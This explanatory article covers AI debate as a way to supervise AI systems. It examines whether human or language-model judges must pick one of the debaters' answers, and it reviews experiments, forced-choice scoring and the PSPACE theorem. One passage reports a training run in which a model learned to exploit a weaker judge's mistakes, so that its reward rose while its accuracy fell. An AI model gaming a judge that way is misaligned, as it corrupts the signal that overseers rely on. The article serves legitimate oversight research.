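# Whether LLM judges in AI debate are restricted to the debaters' answers

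## What does the judge decide in an AI debate?

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems. Two systems, the debaters, argue over a question before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model. The judge's verdict determines each debater's reward in training. In the original version, the judge only names a winner, so the result is always an answer that one of the debaters gave. Some later protocols let the judge reject an answer, spread probability over the answers or leave the question undecided, and a few let the judge answer the question directly.

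### Overseeing work that a judge cannot check

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* to address a limit of human feedback. Developers often train a model by having people rate its outputs, which works only when people can tell good outputs from bad ones. For easy tasks, people can demonstrate what they want. For harder ones, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip, they can't give a demonstration but can still recognize success. For still harder tasks, an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for a person to find. A second AI system could point out the flaw, but its criticism might also be flawed, and so might the criticism of that criticism. In a debate, two systems continue this exchange, attacking each other's claims until the remaining dispute is small enough for a person to check.

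In its post announcing the paper *AI safety via debate* (2018), OpenAI compared the judge to a jury hearing expert witnesses. The jurors know less than the witnesses but may still be able to tell who has the better argument.

The 2018 proposal was meant for human judges. Many later experiments use a language model instead, partly because it is cheaper and faster. The two kinds of judge do not always behave alike, so a rule that suits humans may not suit models. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%. Results for model judges were mixed. In one setting, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90% after reading debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 85% to 79%, a drop just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

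### The 2018 game

The simplest version of the game has five steps:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides which debater wins.
5. The game is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one debater gains the other loses. Each debater tries to maximise its own probability of winning.

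The candidate answers are the ones the debaters choose for themselves in step 2, and neither debater has to defend something false. For step 4, Irving and colleagues suggest an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."

The proposal depends on the empirical claim that, in this game, lying is harder than refuting a lie. If this is true, a debater that lies will usually lose to one that exposes the lie, so training should push both debaters towards honesty. "AI safety via debate" also proves a theorem about idealised judges, which places the questions that debate can settle in the complexity class PSPACE, but it treats the theorem as an analogy and leaves the claim about real judges to experiment.

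"AI safety via debate" uses the question "Where should I go on vacation?" as its running example. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice replies that Bali is out because the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange goes on until one debater no longer expects any further statement to change the judge's mind, and resigns. It does not stop when the judge feels sure, because the judge may be sure of an answer while missing a relevant fact. After the opening answers, the judge may have thought Bali was obviously right, having forgotten about the passport. After Alice's reply, the same judge may have settled on Alaska, not knowing about the expedited service.

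If Alice says "Wait, no…Hawaii!" instead of raising the passport problem, Bob should win, according to Irving and colleagues. Alice had put forward Alaska, Bali was a sufficient objection to it, and changing her answer concedes the point. This holds even though Hawaii is warm, is in the United States, and could well be the best destination of the three. In an ordinary conversation, the switch would count as progress.

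This strictness is necessary because the full tree of arguments for and against every destination is too large for any judge to read. A debate follows one path through the tree, and that path is informative only if each debater has to stand by the position it took. A debater that could switch to a new branch whenever it was losing would make the judge read the whole tree.

The rule also pushes Alice to open with the best answer, as the designers intended. If the judge can rank any two destinations, Bob can beat any opening except the best one by naming a better place, so Alice can win only by opening with the best destination. A debater can therefore propose Hawaii at step 2, as long as at least one of them is good enough to think of it. If neither does, a judge who thinks of Hawaii has no way to say so.

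### Verdict, reward and adopted answer

The judge outputs a verdict, and each debater's reward is a number computed from that verdict. The adopted answer is the one that somebody ends up using. In the vacation game all three match, because the judge says "Bob", Bob gets the reward, and the traveller books Bali. Much confusion about what judges may do comes from treating the three as one thing.

After training, a user can get an answer without a judge's verdict. Irving and colleagues note that at test time it is enough to stop after step 2 and take the trained system's opening answer, without running a debate. The judge's verdicts still matter, but only because they shaped how the system learned to answer. In this case, a rule that confines the judge to the debaters' answers affects the system's incentives during training, and the user never sees it applied.

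*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent Google DeepMind experiment that clearly separates the judge's verdict from the check against a reference answer. The researchers trained a model to play both Alice, who solves a mathematics problem, and Bob, who criticises the solution. A weaker model then decides whether Alice wins, based on the correctness of Alice's final answer. The researchers sample this judge eight times. If six of the eight votes go to Alice, Alice receives 0.75 and Bob 0.25. (The two rewards add up to 1 instead of 0, which doesn't change the incentives.) The researchers also compare Alice's final answer with a reference answer, but only for evaluation.

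Reward and correctness were recorded separately. In a comparison run without Bob, the reward kept rising while the accuracy of Alice's answers fell, because the model was learning to exploit the judge's mistakes. With Bob, the verdicts tracked correctness for much longer, and peak accuracy on held-out problems was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without him.

The same verdict can also produce different rewards. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) asked human judges for a probability on each of two answers and scored each debater by the base-2 logarithm of the probability on that debater's answer. A verdict of 70% to 30% gives the leading debater about −0.51 and the other about −1.74, where zero would be a perfect score. The two scores total −2 at 50–50 and about −2.25 at 70–30, so the game is competitive but not strictly zero-sum. In the training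 runs that *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes, the main reward was instead the difference between the judge model's raw scores (logits) for the two options, with opposite signs for the two debaters.

Even in the 2018 game, the verdict need not answer the question being debated, because Irving and colleagues allow for instructing the judge to punish a debater whose misleading statement the opponent has exposed.

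### What a judge can output

In the vacation question, Alice argues for Alaska and Bob for Bali, but the best choice could be Hawaii, which neither debater has argued for. Whether the judge can give this third answer depends on the kind of output the protocol allows.

| Output the protocol allows | Example verdict | What the judge can do about Hawaii |
|---|---|---|
| A winner | "Bob wins" | Nothing |
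| A ruling on one answer | "Alaska is incorrect" | Refuse Alaska, without naming Hawaii |
| A probability for each answer | "Alaska 30%, Bali 70%" | Stay near 50–50, without naming Hawaii |
| An abstention | "Neither case settles it" | Refuse both answers, without naming Hawaii |
| An answer of the judge's own | "Hawaii" | Name it |

To name a winner, the judge must pick one of the candidate answers. Papers do not always describe it that way. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) write that the judge answers the question after reading the debate. In their setup, the judge must choose between two given answers, and each debater defends one of them, so answering the question means picking the winner.

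A judge that rules on a single answer can reject it. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the judge labels one proposed answer correct or incorrect. It can label "Alaska" incorrect without deciding whether "Bali" is correct.

Probabilities show how sure the judge is, but they do not give the judge more answers to choose from. In the experiments of Michael and colleagues, the judge had to divide 100% between two answers, so a judge who suspected that both were wrong could not report it. Carro and colleagues have the judge pick one of two statements and add a confidence rating from 0 to 100.

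A judge abstains when it picks none of the candidate answers. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* excerpts a research agenda, drafted by Sam Bowman and Tamera Lanham for Anthropic and New York University, that lets a debate go undecided when neither side makes a complete and convincing case. In his talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman (2023) explained that the judge may find that debater A argued much better, answered every objection and was clear throughout, and still enter 50–50 because A has not fully shown that its answer must be right. Bowman accepts that many debates will not resolve, provided that the ones that do resolve come out right. The 2018 paper instead handles ignorance by having a debater argue that the question is too hard to answer and the judge decide whether that argument wins.

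The rarest arrangement lets the judge give its own answer. It dates back to the 2018 paper that introduced AI debate, where the judge could choose any of the ten digits in one variant of a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. This arrangement needs an extra scoring rule, because an answer such as "Hawaii" does not by itself determine which debater, Alice or Bob, has earned the reward.

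### Where the candidate answers come from

When the judge must pick one of the candidate answers, its accuracy can't exceed the correct-candidate rate, which is the share of questions with at least one correct candidate. Even a perfect judge will answer incorrectly when every candidate is wrong.

In most of these experiments, a judge who must choose between the debaters' answers can still reach 100% accuracy, because the researchers take a question with a known answer and assign the right answer to one debater and a wrong one to the other. Michael and colleagues, for example, started from reading-comprehension questions with four options and kept the correct option and the most tempting wrong one. Outside the laboratory, nobody can guarantee that one of the debaters has the correct answer without already knowing what it is.

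Assigned answers also appear in consultancy, the comparison protocol that Michael and colleagues introduced. A single model or person, the consultant, argues for one answer and the judge asks questions. The consultant has a 50% chance of having to defend the wrong answer. The researchers meant this as a worst case of ordinary training on human feedback, where a persuasive system may be wrong and nobody objects. Judges were right 74% of the time in consultancies between humans and 84% in debates. The judge in a consultancy still sees both options and may choose the one that nobody defended. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as this judge, though in daily use the person often sees no second option.

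In an open debate, at least one debater chooses which answer to defend. Both debaters choose in the 2018 game. In the version that Kenton and colleagues tested in 2024, only the protagonist chooses, and the antagonist is automatically assigned the other answer. The protagonist chose correctly on 88% of questions with a source text, 84% of questions without one and 71% of questions with images. Each question had exactly two options, one of them correct, so one debater always had the right answer and the correct-candidate rate stayed at 100%.

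The correct-candidate rate is lower in a proposer-critic debate, the format that Elasky and colleagues use. One model, the proposer, writes a solution. Another, the critic, agrees or disagrees with it but offers no rival solution, and the judge rules the proposal correct or incorrect. Because there is only one candidate, the correct-candidate rate is how often the proposer is right. When the debater models worked alone, their solve rates ran from 65% to 74% on programming problems and were 60.5% and 62.5% on abstract grid puzzles. At those rates, nearly four in ten puzzles would reach the judge without a correct answer. If the judge rules "incorrect" on such a puzzle, the verdict is right and the proposer gets the right training signal, but there is still no answer to adopt.

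## How do experiments limit what a language-model judge can answer?

A language model writes its verdict one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives some probability to every token in its vocabulary. It could therefore write anything after reading a debate over Alaska versus Bali, including "Hawaii" or "both have a point". Most debate experiments impose a forced choice, which requires the judge to pick one of the candidate answers.

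### Narrowing the output to two answers

Experimenters usually start by reducing a multiple-choice question to one correct and one wrong answer, and the judge never sees the other options.

In their 2024 study, Kenton and colleagues prompt the judge to choose one of the debaters' two answers. They number the answers 1 and 2, tell the judge which debater argues for which, and instruct it to reply only with "Answer: 1" or "Answer: 2". A program can extract the number with a simple parsing rule. In a second version of the prompt, the judge explains its reasoning before it gives the number. It could argue for a third answer in the explanation, but it would still have to finish with 1 or 2. Asking for an explanation did not consistently improve accuracy and sometimes lowered it. The researchers suspect that weaker judges followed their own reasoning and disregarded better reasoning from the debaters.

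Experimenters can also ignore what the model writes and compare the probabilities of two tokens. Suppose that a judge gives 30% to "A", 10% to "B" and the remaining 60% to tokens that would begin some other reply. The experimenter throws away the other tokens and rescales the two that are left:

P(A) = 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.10) = 75%

The score does not reflect the 60%. A judge that gave 75% to A, 25% to B and nothing to any other answer from the start would get the same score.

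Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used this calculation to measure GPT-4-Turbo's confidence in its verdicts. Prompting for a single letter moves most of the probability onto A and B, so the rescaling usually hides much less than in the example. For models that continue a text instead of holding a conversation, Khan and colleagues suggest also writing the beginning of the judge's reply, stopping just before the letter.

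Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, compared the probabilities that their judge, GPT-4-Turbo, assigned to the two debaters' names. When they asked it to write its confidence as a number, the numbers were too extreme. After they fine-tuned it on human verdicts, the probabilities of the names matched its accuracy better than the written numbers did.

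Constrained decoding is a stricter technique. Software sets the probability of every token outside an allowed list to zero before the model picks one, so the judge cannot give an invalid reply. A judge that would have said "Hawaii" still produces a vote for Alaska or Bali, and readers of the results can't tell that vote from one the judge would have cast without the constraint. Kenton and colleagues relied on prompts, and Arnesen and colleagues relied on token probabilities.

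A web form limits human judges in the same way. Michael and colleagues let judges write up to 750 characters to the debaters on each turn, so a judge could say that both answers looked wrong and ask about it. But on the form, the judge could only split probability between the two answers.

### What happens to an invalid verdict

A prompt cannot guarantee a valid reply. When the model answers with something other than 1 or 2, the experimenter can ask again, drop the debate from the count or mark the verdict wrong. The choice affects the judge's measured accuracy. If a judge gives 90 valid verdicts in 100 debates and 72 are correct, its accuracy is 80% with the other ten dropped and 72% with them counted as errors. Asking again could give anything from 72% to 82%.

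Kenton and colleagues note that their judges rarely gave invalid answers, and they chart how often this happened on each dataset. They do not state which of the three rules they applied. The choice can hardly matter for most of their results, but the clear exception is Gemma7B, their weakest judge. It failed to answer in debates on three of the nine datasets when the prompt included six worked examples. Some of the transcripts led the researchers to suspect that the longer prompts had left the model unable to format its reply, or to make sense at all. Counting such replies as errors would make a formatting failure look like bad judgement.

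Khan and colleagues give an explicit rule for a missing answer letter, but only for scoring arguments, not for final verdicts. Their strongest debaters drafted 16 versions of each argument, and a model scored each draft by the log probability of the letter the debater was defending. The researchers could see only the five most likely tokens. If the letter was not among them, they gave the draft a score of −100, which was low enough to eliminate it. A reply that favoured neither letter therefore counted heavily against the draft.

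Readers can sometimes tell from published percentages that verdicts are missing. Carro and colleagues (2026) generated 200 debates by presenting 100 pairs of statements in two orders. Their figures for GPT-5.2 (84.85% before debate and 90.40% after) are consistent with 198 debates, and those for Claude Sonnet 4 (85.26% and 78.95%) with 190. A few judgments seem to have been left out, perhaps because of invalid replies. If Claude Sonnet 4's ten apparently missing judgments had counted as errors, its accuracy after debate would be 75% instead of 79%.

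### The two-option experiments of 2023 and 2024

Four studies from 2023 and 2024 established the usual format. Three rely on QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about long texts, and the fourth includes it. The debaters can read the text, usually a science-fiction story, while the judge sees only what they quote. The debaters therefore know more than the judge even when they are no cleverer.

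Michael and colleagues used human judges and, in their main experiment, human debaters, many of them from New York University's debate team. Since the stories were obscure fiction, the judges had almost nothing to go on at first. In 91% of debates they began with a probability between 45% and 55% on each answer. At the end, each judge received a score of

log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability on the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue the debate. Leaving aside the charge for length, a judge at 50–50 scores −1. A judge at 90% scores about −0.15 if right and −3.32 if wrong. This formula rewards judges for reporting what they believe, so a judge with no view does best to stay at 50–50. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate was no better than consultancy, and the researchers thought that the model might simply not argue well enough yet.

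Khan and colleagues found that judges were more accurate when they read debates between language models. The judges read three rounds of argument and picked an answer. Language-model judges were right 76% of the time after a debate, compared with 54% with a single consultant and 48% with neither. For human judges, the figures were 88%, 78% and 60%. Accuracy also rose as the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, but it fell when consultants were more persuasive.

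Before their human experiments, Khan and colleagues checked every question by hand and removed those that did not suit a choice between two answers, such as questions with "none of the above" as an option. This was sensible, because "none of the above" means little when the judge sees only one other answer, but it also removed the questions on which a debater could have argued that the other options were all wrong.

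The human judges gave their verdicts as confidences between 5% and 95%, so the researchers could later set aside the doubtful ones. Discarding verdicts below 75% confidence left 65% of the questions and raised accuracy from 88% to 94%. The judges must therefore have been right on roughly three quarters of the discarded questions, which means that forcing them to choose captured useful information even when they were unsure.

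Kenton and colleagues tested whether these results held outside reading comprehension. They drew 128 questions from each of nine datasets, covering reading, science, mathematics, logic, general knowledge and images, and gave each question exactly two answers. For most multiple-choice datasets, they kept the correct answer and a random wrong one, which may be easier to dismiss than the tempting wrong answers in QuALITY. One set of school mathematics problems came without wrong answers, so the researchers had a model write 32 short programs for each problem and paired one that gave the right result with one that did not. For a set of logic puzzles, they made the wrong answer by negating statements in the correct reasoning.

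Debate gave higher accuracy than consultancy on every type of task, but it did not always beat a judge answering alone. When judges could not see the source text, debate helped all of them except Gemma7B. On text questions where judge and debaters had the same information, GPT-3.5 gained a little from debate and Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant difference. Gemini Pro 1.5, which was also the debater model, did worse after reading a debate than on its own.

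Arnesen and colleagues were the first to show that training models to win debates could raise a judge's accuracy. They had an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model debate copies of itself on QuALITY questions. The judge named a winner and gave a confidence between 50% and 100%, so it could not report that both answers were almost certainly wrong. The researchers counted a verdict as correct if it put more than 50% on the right answer. They rewarded each speech with the judge's expected confidence in that debater's side. They also tried the logarithm and the logit of the confidence as rewards, but models trained on those lost narrowly to the model trained on the plain confidence.

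Training the debaters raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, while training consultants brought no such gain. To find the source of debate's advantage, Arnesen and colleagues compared several formats. Averaged over the stages of training, judges were right 68% of the time with one consultant, 72% when the researchers averaged the verdicts from two separate consultancies (one for each answer), 75% when the judge read both consultants' cases together, and 77% with full debate. Single-round debates, in which neither side could reply to the other, helped judges as much as two-round debates. Most of the benefit therefore came from seeing a case for each answer and comparing them. A judge in this setting that preferred a third answer would have had no case for that answer to read.

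### Experiments in 2026

Experiments still use the two-option format, which has to hold the debaters, as well as the judge, to two fixed answers. Carro and colleagues wrote their own pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. They also instructed each debater to keep to a consistent line of reasoning. Because today's models have been through training that favours truthfulness, the researchers feared that the two debaters would otherwise drift towards a shared position and express it in different words. Khan and colleagues had met a related problem in 2024, when debaters assigned the wrong answer often conceded.

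Carro and colleagues also extended the forced choice to groups of judges. They used panels of three or seven language models so that a vote could not end in a tie. When they required three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to agree on one answer after discussion, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Simple voting caused no such loss. Judges in the minority gave up their answers, some of them correct, in 53.8% of cases when the panel had to agree, compared with 25.1% when they could keep disagreeing.

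In other recent experiments, the judge rules on one proposed answer instead of choosing between two. Elasky and colleagues use this setup in their proposer-critic debates. In the debate-training experiment that Kenton and colleagues published in 2026, the judge likewise decides whether Alice's solution is correct, and Bob has to persuade the judge of the true verdict either way. The researchers found this difficult for Bob to learn. Getting the judge to accept the true solution after Alice had made a mistake seemed considerably harder than pointing out the mistake or exploiting the judge's blind spots.

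### Reading a score when chance is 50%

A judge that flips a coin between two answers, one of them correct, will be right half the time. A score of 76% is therefore less impressive than it would be on an open question, where a random answer is almost never right. One simple way to adjust for this is to assume that the judge knows the answer to some share k of the questions and guesses on the others. Its accuracy a is then

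a = k + (1 − k)/2, which gives k = 2a − 1

At 76% accuracy, k is 52%. The table applies the same formula to the main results. The comparison column gives each study's own baseline for debate, and these baselines differ, so the rows are not a ranking.

| Judges | Comparison | Accuracy in comparison | Accuracy with debate | k in comparison | k with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans, Michael and colleagues | Consultancy | 74% | 84% | 48% | 68% |
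| Humans, Khan and colleagues | No debate | 60% | 88% | 20% | 76% |
| Language models, Khan and colleagues | No debate | 48% | 76% | −4% | 52% |
| Language model, Arnesen and colleagues | Consultancy | 68% | 77% | 36% | 54% |
| Humans, Carro and colleagues | Same judges before debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | −17% | 15% |

The negative values show that judges do not always either know the answer or guess, as the assumption requires. A false belief or a persuasive debater can also lead them to the wrong answer. About half of the human judges in the study by Carro and colleagues began with a false belief about the general topic, which made the false statement more attractive. Debate significantly improved their accuracy from its starting point, but left it not far above chance. In a companion test, other judges read a debate and then answered a related question. Their accuracy was 58.4%, which was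 not statistically distinguishable from chance.

Judges with firm views can also score near 50%. Carro and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 a true general belief about the topic in half of the runs and a false one in the other half. Its overall accuracy was 52.3% before debate and 50.8% after. With the true belief, accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4%, and with the false one it fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. The debates strengthened whatever the judge already believed, but this effect was not visible in the overall accuracy because the two changes were averaged together.

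A forced choice also makes a judge pick an answer when it has no opinion, and language models often pick by position. If the correct answer comes first half the time, a judge that always picks the first answer will score exactly 50%. Khan and colleagues found that the untuned base version of GPT-4 always chose answer A. GPT-4-Turbo was less extreme, but in a quarter of cases it reversed its verdict when the two answers were swapped and was more than 98% confident both times. To offset this, Khan and colleagues had every debate judged in both orders. Kenton and colleagues saw the same bias but found that judging twice did not change average accuracy, so they recommend randomising the order.

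Chance is the right baseline only when the judge knows nothing. On QuALITY this is nearly true of language-model judges, whose 48% without debate is what guessing would give. Human judges reached 60% from the question and the two answers alone. Khan and colleagues therefore also report how much of the gap debate closes between a judge with no help and a judge that reads the whole story:

(accuracy with debate − accuracy with no help) / (accuracy with the story − accuracy with no help)

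Debate closed about 60% of that gap on a set of 400 questions. It may add nothing on questions that the judge can mostly answer already. When GPT-4 both debated and judged on ten standard benchmarks, debate did worse than the best single-model method on nine of them.

High scores can be misleading too. If the debater with the wrong answer always concedes, the judge will be right in every debate. Khan and colleagues point out that this would be useless in practice, where no label shows which debater should concede.

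### One of the two answers is always correct

In all of these two-option experiments, the correct-candidate rate is 100%, even in open debate. For open debate, Kenton and colleagues reused their existing debates. They asked the debater model to answer each question directly, then labelled the debater defending that answer as the protagonist.

Open debate tests whether a judge can resist a capable model's mistake. When the stronger model had chosen wrongly, judges were right much more often in open debate than in open consultancy, where a single model argues for the answer it prefers. When the model had chosen correctly, judges were somewhat less accurate in open debate. The test cannot show what judges do when both debaters are wrong. Kenton and colleagues suggest a future version in which both debaters choose freely and may choose the same answer. They expect this could improve accuracy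 further, but it would also allow debates in which neither debater defends the correct answer.

Suppose that both debaters defended wrong answers on 20% of the questions in a test, as when one argues for Alaska and the other for Bali but the best destination is Hawaii. A judge that had to pick one of the two answers, and was right on 76% of the other questions, would score about 61% overall, however good it was at noticing that both answers were wrong.

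Limiting the judge to two fixed answers can also hide ambiguity in the question. Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, in which their strongest judge had picked the wrong answer. In six, the question was ambiguous and the debater with the wrong answer had found a reading that supported it. In another, settling the dispute required outside information that the judge did not have. A careful person might have declined to choose in all seven, but they count as ordinary mistakes in the accuracy figures.

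## Do debate's theoretical guarantees depend on the restriction?

The best-known theorem about debate concerns questions whose answer is either true or false, so limiting the judge to those two verdicts excludes no possible answer. On an open question, such as where to go on vacation, a judge who must pick one of the debaters' answers can choose the right one only if a debater proposes it. The argument that well-trained debaters will propose the right answer depends on several assumptions that can fail.

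### The PSPACE theorem

For their theorem, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an algorithm, H, which takes the question and the debaters' statements as input and returns 1 for true or 0 for false. H must run in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of its input's length. One debater, Alice, tries to make H return 1, and the other, Bob, tries to make it return 0. Both have unlimited computing power and play optimally, so a debater that can force a win always does.

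The theorem is that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in a debate with a polynomial number of statements gives the correct answer. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is whether the first player can force a win in Go with a turn limit.

The proof starts from what Alice needs to win a debate of a given length. Here q is the question, and x, y and z are statements.

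| Statements | Alice can win if | Class of problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | H(q) = 1 | P |
| One, by Alice | some x gives H(q, x) = 1 | NP |
| Two | some x gives H(q, x, y) = 1 for every y | Σ₂P |
| Polynomially many | some x exists such that for every y, some z exists such that … H(q, x, y, z, …) = 1 | PSPACE |

With two statements, Alice needs an opening statement that wins against every possible reply from Bob. Each further statement adds another "some" if it is Alice's or another "every" if it is Bob's. A standard result in complexity theory is that any PSPACE problem can be written in the form in the last row, with a suitable polynomial-time H. The answer to the problem is then "yes" exactly when Alice wins under optimal play.

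Alice always defends "true" and Bob always defends "false". One of them must be right, so the correct-candidate rate is 100%, and the judge needs no other verdicts.

### Turning a question with many answers into one claim

Irving and colleagues show how a debate can settle a question with many possible answers even when the judge checks only one small fact. Their example is the number of primes below a given number.

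Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes below 16, when there are six. She must also state how many lie below 8, and she correctly answers four, which commits her to three primes from 8 to 15. There are only two, 11 and 13, so Bob picks that range. Alice splits it again and claims one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15. Bob picks the second range. She claims one prime in 12–13 and one in 14–15, and Bob picks 14–15. Alice has to name a prime there, and she names 15. The judge checks 15, finds that it isn't prime, and rules for Bob.

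Each step halves the range, so a dispute about all the numbers up to 2¹⁰⁰ needs only about a hundred steps. The judge does some addition and subtraction and tests one number. If Alice had answered six, her claim about any range Bob picked would have been correct and she would have won.

As in a proposer-critic debate, Bob never had to give the correct answer. The debate replaced the question "How many?" with "Is it seven?", and the verdict was no. The correct count appears only if Alice gives it at the start, as she does when she plays optimally.

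A judge limited to yes or no can also reach an answer that nobody has proposed, but this takes more debates. The count of six is 0110 in binary, so four debates would produce it, each on whether a particular digit is 1. Computer scientists call this a search-to-decision reduction. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes it as the usual way to extend results on yes-or-no problems to problems with longer answers. It works if somebody can divide the answer into yes-or-no questions in advance, which is easier for a number than for a vacation plan.

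### Why best play should produce the best answer

When a question is open-ended, the argument for restricting the judge to the debaters' answers depends on the debaters being free to choose those answers. Suppose the question is where to go on vacation, and the judge prefers Hawaii to every other destination in a direct comparison. Both debaters name a destination at the same time. The debater whose destination the judge prefers gets 1 point and the other gets −1, while identical answers tie.

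A debater that always answers "Hawaii" can never lose. If its opponent gives a different answer 20% of the time, the first debater wins those debates, ties the rest and averages 0.2 points. The opponent averages −0.2 and could raise this to zero by always answering "Hawaii" too. The only equilibrium, or stable outcome, is therefore for both debaters to answer "Hawaii" every time. Restricting the judge to the debaters' answers then does no harm, because both debaters give the best answer.

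The same reasoning applies to the 2018 version, where Alice answers before Bob. Irving and colleagues assume a judge who can rank any pair of destinations. This reasoning requires slightly less, because the judge only has to prefer the best answer to each of the others and may rank the others in any order, or even inconsistently.

### Where the argument can fail

Debaters can't choose their own answers when an experimenter assigns them. If Alice is told to defend Alaska and Bob to defend Bali, neither can propose Hawaii. Irving and colleagues nevertheless recommend assigning one debater the truth and the other a lie in experiments. They reason that if the honest debater beats any liar, honesty is the best strategy, and a debater trained to play optimally would become honest. In their experiment with handwritten digits, the true digit beat all nine false ones on 88.9% of images when the debaters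 revealed six pixels. This is good evidence about how the judge decides in that game, but it can't show whether debaters would find the truth on their own, because the experimenters supplied it.

Debaters that choose their answers freely can still make the same mistake. Suppose each of two debaters, working alone, would answer 70% of questions correctly. If their errors are independent, both are right on 49% of questions and exactly one is right on 42%, so the correct-candidate rate is 91%. If they are copies of one model and always make the same mistakes, the rate is 70%, and the judge never gets to choose between a right and a wrong answer.

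Training may also never reach the equilibrium. Alice has a reason to switch from Alaska to Hawaii only after one of the debaters has tried Hawaii and won. If neither does, they can keep improving their arguments for Alaska and Bali indefinitely.

The judge may also have the wrong preferences. If it wrongly prefers Bali to Hawaii and every other destination, best play leads both debaters to Bali. A judge free to name any destination would also pick Bali if it used the same ranking, so the forced choice doesn't cause this error. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), which introduced a simplified model called feature debate, gives examples that show how much a judge's preferences can vary in how well they track the right answer. They include a system of equations, where it is easy to tell which debater won, as well as a choice of restaurant and a choice between immigration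 policies.

Preferences can also form a cycle. A judge might prefer Bali to Alaska for its warmth, Hawaii to Bali because it requires no passport, and Alaska to Hawaii for its wildlife. If Alice answers first, Bob can always name a destination the judge prefers to hers. If they answer together, the game is rock-paper-scissors, and in equilibrium each debater names each destination a third of the time. Hawaii would then win no more often than the other two, even if it were the best choice. A cycle among worse destinations would not matter as long as Hawaii beat them all.

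### The limit on accuracy

Write c for the correct-candidate rate and a for the judge's accuracy on the questions that have a correct candidate. A forced choice is always wrong on the remaining questions, so

overall accuracy = c × a

Since a is at most 1, accuracy can't exceed c. Better judges and longer debates can raise a, but they can raise c only if they lead the debaters to give different answers.

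The example of debaters that are each right 70% of the time shows what a second candidate can add. With independent errors, the adopted answer is automatically correct on the 49% of questions where both are right. On the 42% where exactly one is right, it depends on the judge. If the judge picks correctly in a share j of those cases,

overall accuracy = 0.49 + 0.42j

This accuracy exceeds the 70% that either debater reaches alone when j is above one half. A judge that is right three times out of four would reach 80.5%, and a perfect judge 91%. If the debaters' errors are completely shared, accuracy on their current answers stays at 70% whichever one the judge picks, though debate could still improve the debaters through training.

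### Guarantees that need one honest party

*Refereed Delegation of Computation* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2013) had already studied a similar problem in cloud computing, where a client pays two or more servers to run a program that is too slow for its own machine. If the servers return the same output, the client accepts it. If they disagree, the client can have them find the first step where their computations differ, and then run that step itself. The client is guaranteed the correct output as long as at least one server is honest. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum built Quin, a prototype for Windows programs, and found it practical on real cloud servers.

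The client is a judge restricted to the servers' answers, and this restriction is safe when at least one server is honest. The client has specified the program, so an honest server only has to run it to get the right output, which makes the correct-candidate rate 100%. An AI debater can be honest and still be wrong, because it hasn't been given a program that finds the right answer to a question such as where to go on vacation. The guarantee fails if all the servers are dishonest, because they can agree on a false output and leave the client with no dispute to referee.

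Later versions keep the same structure. In *Refereed Delegation of Computation Using Smart Contracts*, a program on a blockchain replaces the client as referee and determines the result from the servers' outputs.

Doubly-efficient debate applies a similar idea to tasks that depend on human judgement. The 2018 theorem allows the debaters unlimited computing power, so an honest debater might need an impossibly long time to defend the truth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed protocols in which the honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against a dishonest one with unlimited power. The verifier, which plays the part of the judge, outputs 1 or 0. They prove two guarantees:

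- If the correct answer is yes, an honest Alice gets a 1 with probability at least c*, whatever Bob does.
- If the correct answer is no, an honest Bob keeps the probability of a 1 to at most s*, whatever Alice does.

Here c* is above one half and s* is below it. Only the debater on the correct side has to be honest.

In the simplest version, Alice writes out every step of her reasoning, Bob points to a step he says is wrong, and the verifier checks only that step. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the reasoning is. For example, if Alice drafted a long contract, a person would need to check only a few sentences.

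Human judgements vary, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove a version in which c* is 3/5 and s* is 2/5. In their example, a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, Alice excludes a study because she claims 75% of people would find a clear flaw in its methods. When Bob objects, the verifier puts the question to human raters, and Alice wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to 75%. If each verdict has a 60% chance of being correct, the majority verdict from 101 independent repetitions would be correct about 98% of the time. This version requires that small changes in people's judgements have only a limited effect on the final answer.

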